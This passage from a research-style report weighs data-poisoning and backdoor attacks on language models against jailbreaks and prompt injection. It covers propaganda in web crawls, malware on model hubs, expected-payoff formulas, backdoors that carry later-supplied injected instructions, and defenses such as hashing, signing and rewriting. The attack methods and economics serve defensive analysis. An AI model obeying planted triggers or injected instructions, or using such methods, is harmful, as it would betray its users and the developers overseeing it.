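Newer models may have learned something from the network. DFRLab thinks the network's pages will almost certainly skew future answers, but could not test this because the large open base model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, has no training data from after December 2023. Instead, DFRLab tested older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continued correctly. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing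 from a site in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although nearly 10,000 of the site's pages had been archived. An archived page may therefore never reach a model. Even a model that can reproduce an article may contradict it when someone asks about the subject.

About 4% of the pages Ai2 started with remained after its first filters and the removal of duplicates. At that rate, roughly 1,500 of the 40,000 Pravda pages would remain, perhaps fewer, because the network mostly copies other outlets' articles. DFRLab cites the 250-document study as a reason for alarm, but that study tested whether documents could make a model produce gibberish, not whether they could change its account of a war.

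Whether propaganda gets into training data also depends partly on luck. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media, used a script to load each article on its sites, so Common Crawl saved only empty pages, just as it saves empty advertising slots. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles cite the Pravda network's sites, which gives the network a second way into training data. Some developers already take precautions, such as the makers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, who excluded the Pravda network's domains from their training data.

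### State media in training data

The best evidence that outsiders' text has already changed commercial models comes from a study of Chinese state-controlled news, whose publishers probably weren't thinking of AI. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a public training dataset called CulturaX for text matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the text.

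The researchers then pretrained Llama 2 13B further on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favorable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text shifted its answers in the same direction, but less strongly. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before and trained on these articles last, so the same number scattered through a much larger Chinese corpus would probably have less effect.

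Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English and compared the answers. Nine annotators rated the Chinese answer as more favorable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments more favorably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Chinese speakers may simply write more favorably about China. The researchers accept that no single result is decisive. They liken the mechanism to data poisoning but believe the influence has so far been unintentional.

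A government that wanted to do this deliberately would find it easiest in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

### Malware on model-sharing sites

Criminals use model-sharing sites, but the confirmed cases involve ordinary malware. On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository on Hugging Face that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. A script in the repository downloaded a program that steals information from Windows computers, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The page showed 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that this figure was almost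 certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. The number of real victims is therefore unknown.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four more pieces of real malware on Hugging Face. One opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of the researchers' report, and Amazon, which was hosting the attacker's server, acted against it.

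Some formats for storing models allow a file to run code as soon as a program loads it, so an attack can succeed before the model answers a question, even if the weights are normal. No public case seems to involve a criminal who altered a model's behavior instead, as Microsoft and Mithril Security did in their demonstrations. Thieves have little reason to do so, because malware can work the first time someone opens the file, while a backdoored model is useful to them only if the victim gives it access to something valuable and the trigger then appears in its input.

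### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly to punish companies that train on their work without permission. The best-known tool is Nightshade, a free program that Ben Zhao's team at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. It slightly changes the pixels of an artwork so that an image model trained on it learns to draw the wrong thing, such as a cat when someone asks for a dog. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a popular model's response to one prompt.

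Programmers have similar tools, such as the service described in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that feeds faulty code to AI crawlers. But nobody appears to have shown that either kind of protest made a commercial model worse.

Protesters may not need to keep their attacks secret. Unlike criminals, they benefit from publicity, because the fear of poison might persuade a company to ask for permission or stay away. If a developer learns of the protest and filters out or avoids the poisoned sites, the protesters also get what they wanted.

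Labelers are in a better position to do damage. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) quotes a practitioner who wrote that a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the labeling of training data, "harming the models". The anonymous answer doesn't give the number of bad labels or the effect on customers.

### What practitioners report

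The same survey was meant to count incidents that never reached the news. Of 139 practitioners, 24 (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system. Only five described attacks on machine learning itself, and two of those were poisoning. One of the two poisoning reports was a vague remark about systems retrained to give false outputs. Another respondent had seen what looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter that had let one family of malware dominate the data.

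Two cases among 139 people is 1.4%. Even if the sample were random, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 5%, and the researchers recruited these volunteers mostly through personal contacts and online communities.

Companies worried about poisoning before anyone had counted cases. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organizations and asked which attack would affect them most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, and backdoors got four. Nobody chose supply-chain attacks, which criminals later used on Hugging Face. One security analyst said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with fraudulent emails and ordinary malware.

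A financial company in that study cited the chatbot Tay as its reason for worrying. Within 24 hours of launch, Tay was posting abuse because it had retrained on users' hostile messages, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026). Tay would also repeat messages on request, so some of its worst posts required no retraining. Few developers now let a public chatbot retrain on strangers' messages without checks.

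Kakkad and colleagues' own survey is too small to show how common attacks are. It covered 12 professionals, some of them recruited through a 2023 conference, and 15 students. Five of the eight professionals who had worked with neural networks named poisoning as the attack that best described the danger. The researchers asked the students mainly about two training exercises, one on poisoning a bakery's chatbot, so the study doesn't really compare how the two groups rate the threat.

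*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* suggests a reason why there have been few incidents. Of 271 practitioners surveyed in 2023, only 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data. But this refers to the finished dataset. About one in six of those who kept their data closed took more than half of it from public sources, where a stranger could have changed it before they collected it. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models made by someone else, and would have inherited any backdoors in them.

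These surveys mostly reached companies that use machine learning for their own purposes, so they are weak evidence about the few developers that pretrain large language models. Those developers are the most important targets for poisoned web data.

### What silence shows

The simplest explanation for the thin record is that few people have tried. Another is that some attackers have succeeded without anyone noticing.

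A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against some attacks than others. If each successful attack independently has a chance d of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of N attacks is (1 − d)ᴺ. For a crude attack that makes money, d might be 50%, and five such attacks would all stay secret only about 3% of the time. For a backdoor whose owner is waiting for the right moment to use it, d might be 1%, and five would all stay secret about 95% of the time. It would take roughly 345 of these backdoors for the chance of hearing about none to fall to about 3%. Both values of d are invented, but the true ones probably differ a great deal too.

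Attackers who want money usually have to do something visible, such as logging in with stolen passwords or moving funds, and victims complain. The reverse shell on Hugging Face had to contact a server, which gave investigators an address to report. The lack of similar traces from poisoned models suggests that criminals rarely use them.

But some profitable poisoning would leave no such traces. If a chatbot recommended one brand of printer slightly too often, customers would have no reason to complain, and the manufacturer would profit without stealing anything. A spy who planted a backdoor for use in a war might not use it for years.

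A lack of reported attacks is also weaker evidence that attacks are rare if nobody is looking for them. In Siva Kumar and colleagues' interviews, 22 of the 25 organizations that answered said they lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. In the 2023 survey, practitioners rated how detectable attacks are on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers had to discard the question because the answers centered on 50 with a wide spread, as they might if people were guessing.

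Delay may partly explain the lack of reported attacks. Souly and colleagues published their 250-document result in October 2025, and Hu and colleagues published their agent backdoor a year later. Anyone who copied either method would have to wait for a crawler to collect the poisoned data and for a developer to train and release a model.

Future discoveries could help show which of the two explanations is right. If few people have tried these attacks, developers who run new scanners on their old models and search their stored data should keep finding nothing, and thieves should go on using ordinary malware. If hidden backdoors are common, some of those searches should find one. An attacker who used a backdoor's trigger might also cause incidents around the same time in separate products built on the same model. Developers could make it easier to judge between the explanations by publishing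 the results of their searches, including those that found nothing.

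## Training-time and inference-time attacks compared by cost, stealth and payoff

So few people have poisoned a model, perhaps partly because attacking a finished one is usually more rewarding. A jailbreaker gets results at once, while someone who poisons web text has to wait months and, if the aim is to slant the model's answers slightly, may never learn whether the text caused the slant. Poisoning is still attractive because a successful attack could reach every user.

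Prompt injection can also reach many people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who hides instructions in an email and sends it to a thousand inboxes, hoping that agents will summarize it. But the attacker still has to get the text to each victim's agent, which isn't necessary with a backdoor because it is already inside the model.

### The odds against a finished model

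The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These are techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. But they are getting harder to find for some models. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

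Later results are mixed. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the need for experts. But OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

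The attempts themselves are cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 6 cents, and 200 attempts cost about $11. Skilled labor is the larger expense. A prompt injector doesn't even pay for the tokens, because the victim's agent reads the injected text.

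Prompt injection has become less reliable, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The system card for Fable 5.1 includes results from a benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security company, built from 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. Fable 5.1 followed the hidden instruction 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0%. For other developers' models, the lowest 15-attempt rate was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

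Attackers who adapt to their target do better. The table shows Fable 5.1's results in Anthropic's other tests, with and without extra defenses against injection.

| Agent's task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no extra defenses | Successful attempts, extra defenses | Scenarios with any success, extra defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
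| Coding, newer automated attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding figures are close to a worst case, because Gray Swan trained the attackers on the same 40 scenarios it tested. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The model's own safeguards also contributed to the high rates, because when a filter blocks a request that looks like dangerous cybersecurity work, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. Without the extra defenses, the newer attacker succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered.

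Retrying makes an injection more likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee it. VentureBeat reported that an injection against an earlier model, Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been almost certain after 25, so some situations must have resisted the attack much better than others.

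### A simple model of the payoff

The expected payoff of a poisoning campaign is roughly

p₁p₂p₃NV − C,

where p₁ is the chance that enough poison enters the training data, p₂ the chance that the planted behavior survives later training, and p₃ the chance that nobody discovers it before it pays off. N is the number of victims, V is what each is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of the campaign. For prompt injection, the expected payoff is

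n(sV − c),

where n is the number of attempts, each on a different target, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and c is its cost.

Suppose a thief wants to steal something worth $20 from each victim. An injection costs 1 cent to deliver and succeeds 0.1% of the time, the single-attempt rate for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark. A million attempts bring in $20,000 and cost $10,000, leaving a profit of $10,000. Against a weaker agent that follows 2% of injections, the profit would be $390,000.

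Suppose the thief could instead spend $20,000 on poisoning, with a 20% chance of getting enough text into the data, a 10% chance that the behavior survives and a 25% chance that it stays hidden. These figures are invented. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 0.5% chance of success, so the campaign breaks even only if success is worth $4 million, or 200,000 victims at $20 each. Matching the $10,000 profit from injection would take 300,000 victims. If the behavior were certain to survive, the break-even point would fall to 20,000 victims.

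The formula makes poisoning look better than it is, because an attack with more victims is less likely to stay hidden. Lai and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff in their experiment on agents that contact an attacker's server. An agent that contacts the server on every prompt gives the attacker the widest coverage, but a developer could easily catch it by checking a random sample of its work.

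Suppose the 25% covers only discovery before release, and each theft afterwards has a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing the backdoor. The thief would rob about 10,000 people on average before someone discovered the backdoor, even if millions used the model. At $20 each, that comes to $200,000, and a 0.5% chance of $200,000 is worth $1,000. To break even, the thief would have to steal $400 from each victim.

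A spy may need only one victim. The same $20,000 campaign could be worthwhile if access to a single network were worth more than $4 million and the backdoor worked when the spy used it. Using it once would also add very little to the risk of exposure.

### Discovery and repair

A jailbreaker's prompts pass through the developer's servers, so the developer has a chance to notice them. OpenAI looks for abuse both during and after conversations, and has trained Astra to be more cautious with users it flags as high-risk. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic checked the examples and reviewed recent usage. According to SecurityWeek, it concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

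A prompt injector needs no account with the developer, so the developer may have no one to ban. But the hidden text has to reach the agent, and Anthropic's products scan what an agent reads before it acts. In some products, another filter checks the action. A poisoner is the least likely to be caught during the attack, because adding a web page to a training set doesn't trigger an alert on any account. Investigators may later find the page in the developer's archive.

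Developers can repair a jailbreak quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A jailbreak then prompted US export controls. By July 1, the model was back with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). Such a filter runs alongside the model, so adding one doesn't require retraining. OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks it has already found, which makes an old technique less likely to work on the next release.

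A developer that knows a backdoor's trigger can quickly block it with a filter, or switch users to an earlier model while it looks for a permanent fix. Finding the backdoor takes longer. A filter also leaves the planted behavior in the weights, and removing that behavior takes targeted editing, further training or, at worst, a new pretraining run. If the weights are public, the developer can't add a filter to other people's copies or make anyone replace their copy with a clean one.

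### Triggers that an attacker supplies later

Some attacks combine poisoning with prompt injection. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) describes an attacker who can add a small amount of data to the fine-tuning set, perhaps by working as a labeler. Each poisoned example contains an ordinary instruction and a second one inside a trigger, and the answer follows only the second. The model learns to follow whatever instruction the trigger surrounds. After the model is released, the attacker puts a new instruction inside the trigger in a document or web page that the model will read.

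The attacker can therefore choose the payload long after training. The planted behavior also works against the common defense of training models to ignore instructions in the material they read. Boisvert and colleagues likewise found that poisoned training made agents far more likely to obey hidden instructions.

A poisoner who plants a trigger can get some of the feedback that a jailbreaker gets. Once the model is released, the attacker can test the trigger from their own account, or on their own computer if the weights are public, before using it on a target. Testing on the developer's servers would leave the trigger in the logs, but the developer might not recognize it.

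The combination is still a poor choice for a stranger with one target. Suppose ordinary injections succeed 0.1% of the time, a working trigger raises this to 50%, and the poisoning has a 0.5% chance of success, as before. One attempt then succeeds about 0.35% of the time, while four independent ordinary injections would succeed about 0.4% of the time. Poisoning makes more sense if a second attempt would alert the target, or if the attacker has many targets. Against 20 targets, a working trigger would succeed about ten times, while one ordinary injection per target would probably fail every time.

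Defenses that check an agent's actions should still help, because a command to send private files to a stranger looks the same whatever caused it. An attacker could try a less conspicuous action, which the trigger would make the agent more likely to carry out.

### Which attackers would choose poisoning

A jailbreak suits a vandal who wants to embarrass an AI company, because it produces an offensive answer they can post the same day. Poisoning may produce nothing, so it better suits protesters, who can add poison to work they were going to publish anyway.

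Most criminals should also prefer to attack finished models or use ordinary malware. They want money soon, and each theft through a backdoor increases the risk that someone will find it. Doctoring an open-weight model is cheap and avoids the long wait for a model to be trained, but a criminal who can persuade people to download a file would usually make money faster by putting malware in it.

Propagandists have a stronger reason to poison training data. If shifting one chatbot user's opinion were worth 5 cents, shifting the opinions of 100 million users would be worth $5 million, slightly more than the break-even figure in the example. Propagandists may not have to spend the $20,000, because they already publish the text for other reasons. The same pages can also influence chatbots that search the web, and the propagandist can see those results within days. A rational propagandist would therefore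 write mainly for live search and treat any effect on training as a bonus. Much the same is true of dishonest advertisers.

An intelligence service can wait, and may value one target at millions of dollars. It could also run 200 poisoning campaigns for $4 million in total. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one working backdoor would be 63%. The chances would not really be independent, because a filter that catches one campaign may catch the rest. A service that needs access this month would do better with prompt injection or conventional hacking. Poisoning is more useful for access it might want years from now, and recruiting an insider would improve the odds.

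Insiders have the least need for jailbreaks. Anthropic tests with "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have reduced training against harmful requests, and an employee who could run such a copy would have few safeguards to get around. The same employee might be almost certain of getting poison into the data and could test whether the resulting behavior survives. If this raised the chance of survival to 90% and the chance of staying hidden to 50%, the overall chance of success would be 45%. At the same $20,000 cost, the attack would break even if success were worth about $44,000.

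But insiders also risk their jobs and their freedom. If an employee values avoiding punishment at $1 million and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the break-even value rises to about $1.2 million. Few employees with a grudge would gain that much. A foreign government might pay that much, and an executive who wanted lasting control over a widely used model might value it at well over that amount.

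## Controls that protect data and weights during training

A developer can make all of these attacks harder by controlling what enters the training data and who can change the data, code and weights afterwards. Unlike filters and backdoor scanners, most of the controls below don't have to recognize anything malicious, so they can help even when poisoned data looks ordinary. For the same reason, many of them also protect files that are already poisoned.

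### Hashes and snapshots

The digital fingerprints that protect image datasets against expired domains are usually cryptographic hashes. A hash turns a file into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. Checking hashes also discards harmless images that a site has resized or recompressed, and it doesn't catch images that were already malicious when the dataset's maker listed them. *Sentry* (2025) applies digital signatures to whole datasets as well as models, but these also don't catch data that was malicious when it was signed.

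Carlini and colleagues propose copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, which would make it harder for attackers to time malicious edits. Suppose copying takes 24 hours and volunteers undo a malicious edit after one hour. An attacker who knows when the copying program will reach the article can be almost certain of getting the edit copied. If the order is random, the chance falls to about one in 24. Holding the snapshot back for a few days, then dropping edits that volunteers reverted in the meantime, would remove nearly everything the volunteers noticed. Neither measure helps against a plausible falsehood that nobody reverts.

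### Comments and doubtful sources

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes three ways to deal with poisoned comments but doesn't test them. Developers could remove comments before filtering a page, or filter them separately. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare snapshots of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier.

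Removing comments is the most thorough of these controls, but it would lose some useful discussion, and forum pages consist mostly of posts. Lower sampling weights would be less effective. If a developer included such pages half as often, an attacker would need about 12,600 comments instead of 6,300 to get 250 into the corpus, which is still easy for a spammer. Comparing snapshots would flag many innocent comments and miss any that were already there at the first crawl. None of the three controls affects attackers who own their websites.

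Website software may be a better place to intervene. WordPress runs about 66,500 of the roughly 84,400 pages in the study that accept comments without an account, so a change to its default settings could close most of them to such comments.

### Rewriting the corpus

Rewriting web text with a model removes gibberish poison far better than it removes slanted claims. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, and the gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and the slanted claims in 65.3%. At those rates, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents to survive rewriting would have to get about 21,000 documents past the filters if they contained gibberish, or about 380 if they contained slanted claims.

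After paraphrasing, the trigger remained in 6.7% of the jailbreak poison documents and the harmful answer in 70%. A model trained on the paraphrased text might therefore learn some harmful behavior without the trigger that was meant to hide it, which would make ordinary safety tests more likely to detect the behavior. Nobody has tried paraphrasing on Hu and colleagues' agent poison, but a good paraphrase would probably keep both the planted rule and the company name that served as the trigger.

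In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) used rewriting as a defense for fine-tuning data. For each training example, their program finds the most similar examples in a trusted collection and shows them to a rewriting model, which produces a harmless version of the training example. They tested this against five backdoors in four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The attack success rates below are averages over all the backdoors and models, with one response per prompt. The times cover rewriting through testing for one backdoor in the largest model.

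| Defense | Attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW, which changes the fine-tuning method | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen, which checks tokens as the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting did better than the other defenses and didn't lower average scores on ordinary benchmarks. The developer also does it only once, whereas CleanGen slows down every answer the model gives. But a backdoor that works 30.7% of the time is still serious. Halloran and Bhatt prove that trusted examples raise the probability of a harmless rewrite, but their theorem doesn't establish by how much.

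They also tested poisoned data without a trigger, following Bowen and colleagues in making 2% of the examples harmful. The four models complied with an average of 13% of harmful requests before the attack, 69% after it, and 31% when the developer had rewritten the data first.

Rewriting a pretraining corpus would take far more computation. By the usual rules of thumb, rewriting 5.9 trillion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about a sixth of the computation needed to train Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model on them. The rewriting model also becomes a target. Someone who tampered with it could affect every document, and a web page might contain instructions meant to hijack it.

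### Access, approval and logs

Suppose an engineer wants to add a poisoned file to the last dataset a model trains on before release. Access limits stop the attempt if the engineer's account can't write to that dataset. If it can, but a second employee must approve every change, the engineer has to recruit or fool a colleague.

A reviewer may not be hard to fool. If 100 of a file's 100,000 training examples are poisoned and the reviewer reads 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned example is about 63%, and the reviewer still has to recognize it. Two-person approval works better for changes small enough to read in full, such as an edit to the training code.

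A tamper-evident log makes it hard to cover up a change afterwards. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Editing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. If the company regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, even an executive who controls the log can't quietly rewrite its history. The log can still contain entries that were false when someone wrote them, and it can't help with actions that the system never recorded.

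A build record links a finished file to the inputs used to make it. For a checkpoint, it could hold the hashes of the training data, the code and the previous checkpoint. An investigator who found a poisoned file could then trace every model that descended from it.

Hashing the largest models takes time because they exceed a terabyte. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing one terabyte takes more than eight minutes, and the developer has to repeat it after every change. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes moving this work to the graphics chips that already hold the weights.

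### Signing and verifying a model

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released free software for signing models, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The publisher's computer hashes every file in the release, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file. NVIDIA describes the same format for the models in its catalog. With the signing service Sigstore, the publisher can log in through an identity provider instead of guarding a key for years. A public log records the signing, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

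To verify the model, a user runs a command that names the expected publisher and identity provider, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. The program hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks that the signature belongs to the named publisher. If even one weight has changed since signing, the hashes don't match and verification fails.

Suppose the publisher signs the recipe assistant with the lighthouse backdoor. The user's copy has the same hashes as the backdoored original, so every check succeeds. Google (2025) accurately says that users can verify that a model "is exactly the model that was created by the developers". The signature identifies the publisher and shows that the files haven't changed since they were signed, but it can't show that they had no backdoor at that point.

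Signing protects only the files that the manifest covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that people often sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files that control how software uses them. An attacker can then change the system's behavior without touching the weights. Signing the entire release and checking all of it before use prevents this attack. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that this check is still a manual step on the servers that run models.

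Many users never run the signed files, because they download a compressed copy that somebody else made. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded enough about the compression for an outsider to repeat it exactly. A dishonest person could add a backdoor while converting a model and sign the result with a valid signature.

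This problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs and filled in the missing details, which were a compiler setting and, in some cases, the exact recipe for each part of the model. They reproduced seven of eight compressed files bit for bit on one common type of processor. If everyone used the same compiler setting, untampered conversions would match on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss in quality. Any mismatch would be evidence of tampering. However, an untampered conversion of a malicious original also matches, so this check wouldn't catch the backdoors that appear only after compression.

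### The Miasma worm

On June 1, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 32 software packages from the company Red Hat, in a campaign they called Miasma. The malicious versions carried genuine signed build records. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 of these versions, which stole passwords and access keys from any computer that installed them and tried to spread to other packages. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the packages were parts of a web interface, not AI models, but they relied on the kinds of control that developers are now adopting for models.

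*Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) describes how attackers who had taken over an employee's GitHub account published packages through npm, a package registry. They couldn't change the main copy of the code without a reviewed request, so they created temporary side copies, called branches, some of which existed for only a second. Each branch contained a fake release program with the same filename as the real one. npm checked the organization, the repository and the filename, but not the branch, so it accepted the packages. Proulx inferred the registry settings from what the attackers managed to do, and nobody had confirmed how they got the account.

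The build records were accurate. They named the temporary branch, so anyone who had compared it with Red Hat's usual release branch would have seen the problem. Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) also reports that the attackers bypassed code review and that the records were valid. The forged records Microsoft mentions relate to other packages, which the worm republished after stealing their owners' credentials.

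A similar attack three weeks earlier exploited a different weakness. The attackers got malicious code into storage that one of the TanStack project's release programs later used, then stole the program's publishing credential while it ran. The worm then infected more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The build records named the correct branch, so checking the branch would not have helped. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the main standard for build records, says that its stricter level, which isolates builds from one another, would have prevented the theft.

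Isolation alone probably wouldn't have stopped Miasma, because the attackers ran their own build rather than interfering with someone else's. A developer that signs checkpoints would therefore need both isolated training jobs and a rule about which code, data and approvals a valid record must show. Even then, as SLSA acknowledges, a record can't show whether the approved code was written with good intentions.

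Waiting a few days before installing new packages might have worked better than either. npm had removed the malicious Red Hat versions by that evening, so a company that waited would have avoided them.

### Proving what a model trained on

A customer or regulator might want proof that a developer trained a model on the data it disclosed and nothing else. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed that developers commit to hashes of the training data, code and checkpoints, so that they can't change their account later. A verifier then reruns selected stretches of training and checks that each one roughly reproduces the next checkpoint. Another test takes less computation. Models predict text they have just trained on a little better than similar text they haven't, so the verifier can check whether the listed data had that effect.

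Rerunning 1% of the training takes about 1% of the original run's compute, but it can easily miss a small change. If an insider tampered with one of 1,000 stretches of training and the verifier reran ten, the verifier would have a 1% chance of picking the altered one. Liu and Tsai similarly derive that, for spot checks on compressed models, the number of checks must grow in proportion to N/m to keep the chance of detection constant, where N is the number of pieces and m is the number altered.

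Results also vary slightly between runs that nobody has tampered with, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can try to hide changes within that tolerance. Liu and Tsai found that in compressed models, ordinary variation between computers could hide small changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and a targeted edit could evade their statistical tests entirely.

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, a developer can prove that every step was correct without revealing the data or the weights. This removes the need for spot checks, but producing the proof takes an enormous amount of computation. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step, on 16 images, for a classifier with 10 million parameters. Olmo 3's larger model has 3,200 times as many parameters. Special hardware can instead sign a statement of which program ran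 on which inputs. This is much closer to practical use, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker.

All three methods are aimed at developers and insiders who lie about the training data. They don't help when a developer unknowingly includes a stranger's malicious web page, because the proof would correctly show that the model trained on it. They would still preserve an exact list of the data for investigators to search later.

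### Limiting what an agent can do

The limits Hu and colleagues recommend for agents reduce the harm from a backdoor even if nobody finds it. For example, an agent that can connect only to the company's code repository and an approved package store can't download the attacker's script.

Approved connections can still carry stolen data. Miasma uploaded many of the credentials it found to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts, according to Microsoft. A rule that allowed GitHub and blocked unfamiliar servers would not have stopped these uploads. An agent that only needs to read code should therefore have a credential that can't create repositories.

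The limits also have to cover the program that runs the model. Proulx found that the attackers had planted settings files that made coding tools, including Claude Code, run malware as soon as someone opened the project, without the model having to issue a command. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* reported that the worm later reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories and set similar traps there. GitHub disabled the repositories, and Microsoft said they were restored after a review, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026).

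Requiring a person to approve risky commands helps if such commands are rare. Someone who has to approve 300 harmless commands a day will probably stop reading them. Limiting an agent's actions also doesn't prevent the model from giving slanted advice or writing flawed code that an employee then accepts.

### Official guidance and the laboratories

Government guidance recommends many of these controls but doesn't require them. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, with agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, published *AI Data Security*. It covers the expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks and advises dataset makers to publish hashes. It also recommends signing approved changes to data and recording the data's origin in a log that allows additions but no edits. This is practical advice for a company with its own datasets, but a pretraining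 team can't use a hash or a signature to decide which of several billion web pages to trust.

The US standards agency NIST updated its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. For generative AI, NIST treats poisoned data and doctored models as supply-chain problems. It suggests checking hashes, but also treating a model as an untrusted part of a larger system and designing the rest of that system to limit the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend a similar approach for agents.

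The leading laboratories have said more about preventing theft than about preventing tampering. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it emphasized keeping model weights from leaving the company. One new measure limits how fast data can flow out of its systems, so that copying something as large as a model takes long enough for staff to notice. This limit doesn't stop an insider from altering the weights in place. Another measure requires two people to authorize access to the weights, which helps prevent both theft and tampering.

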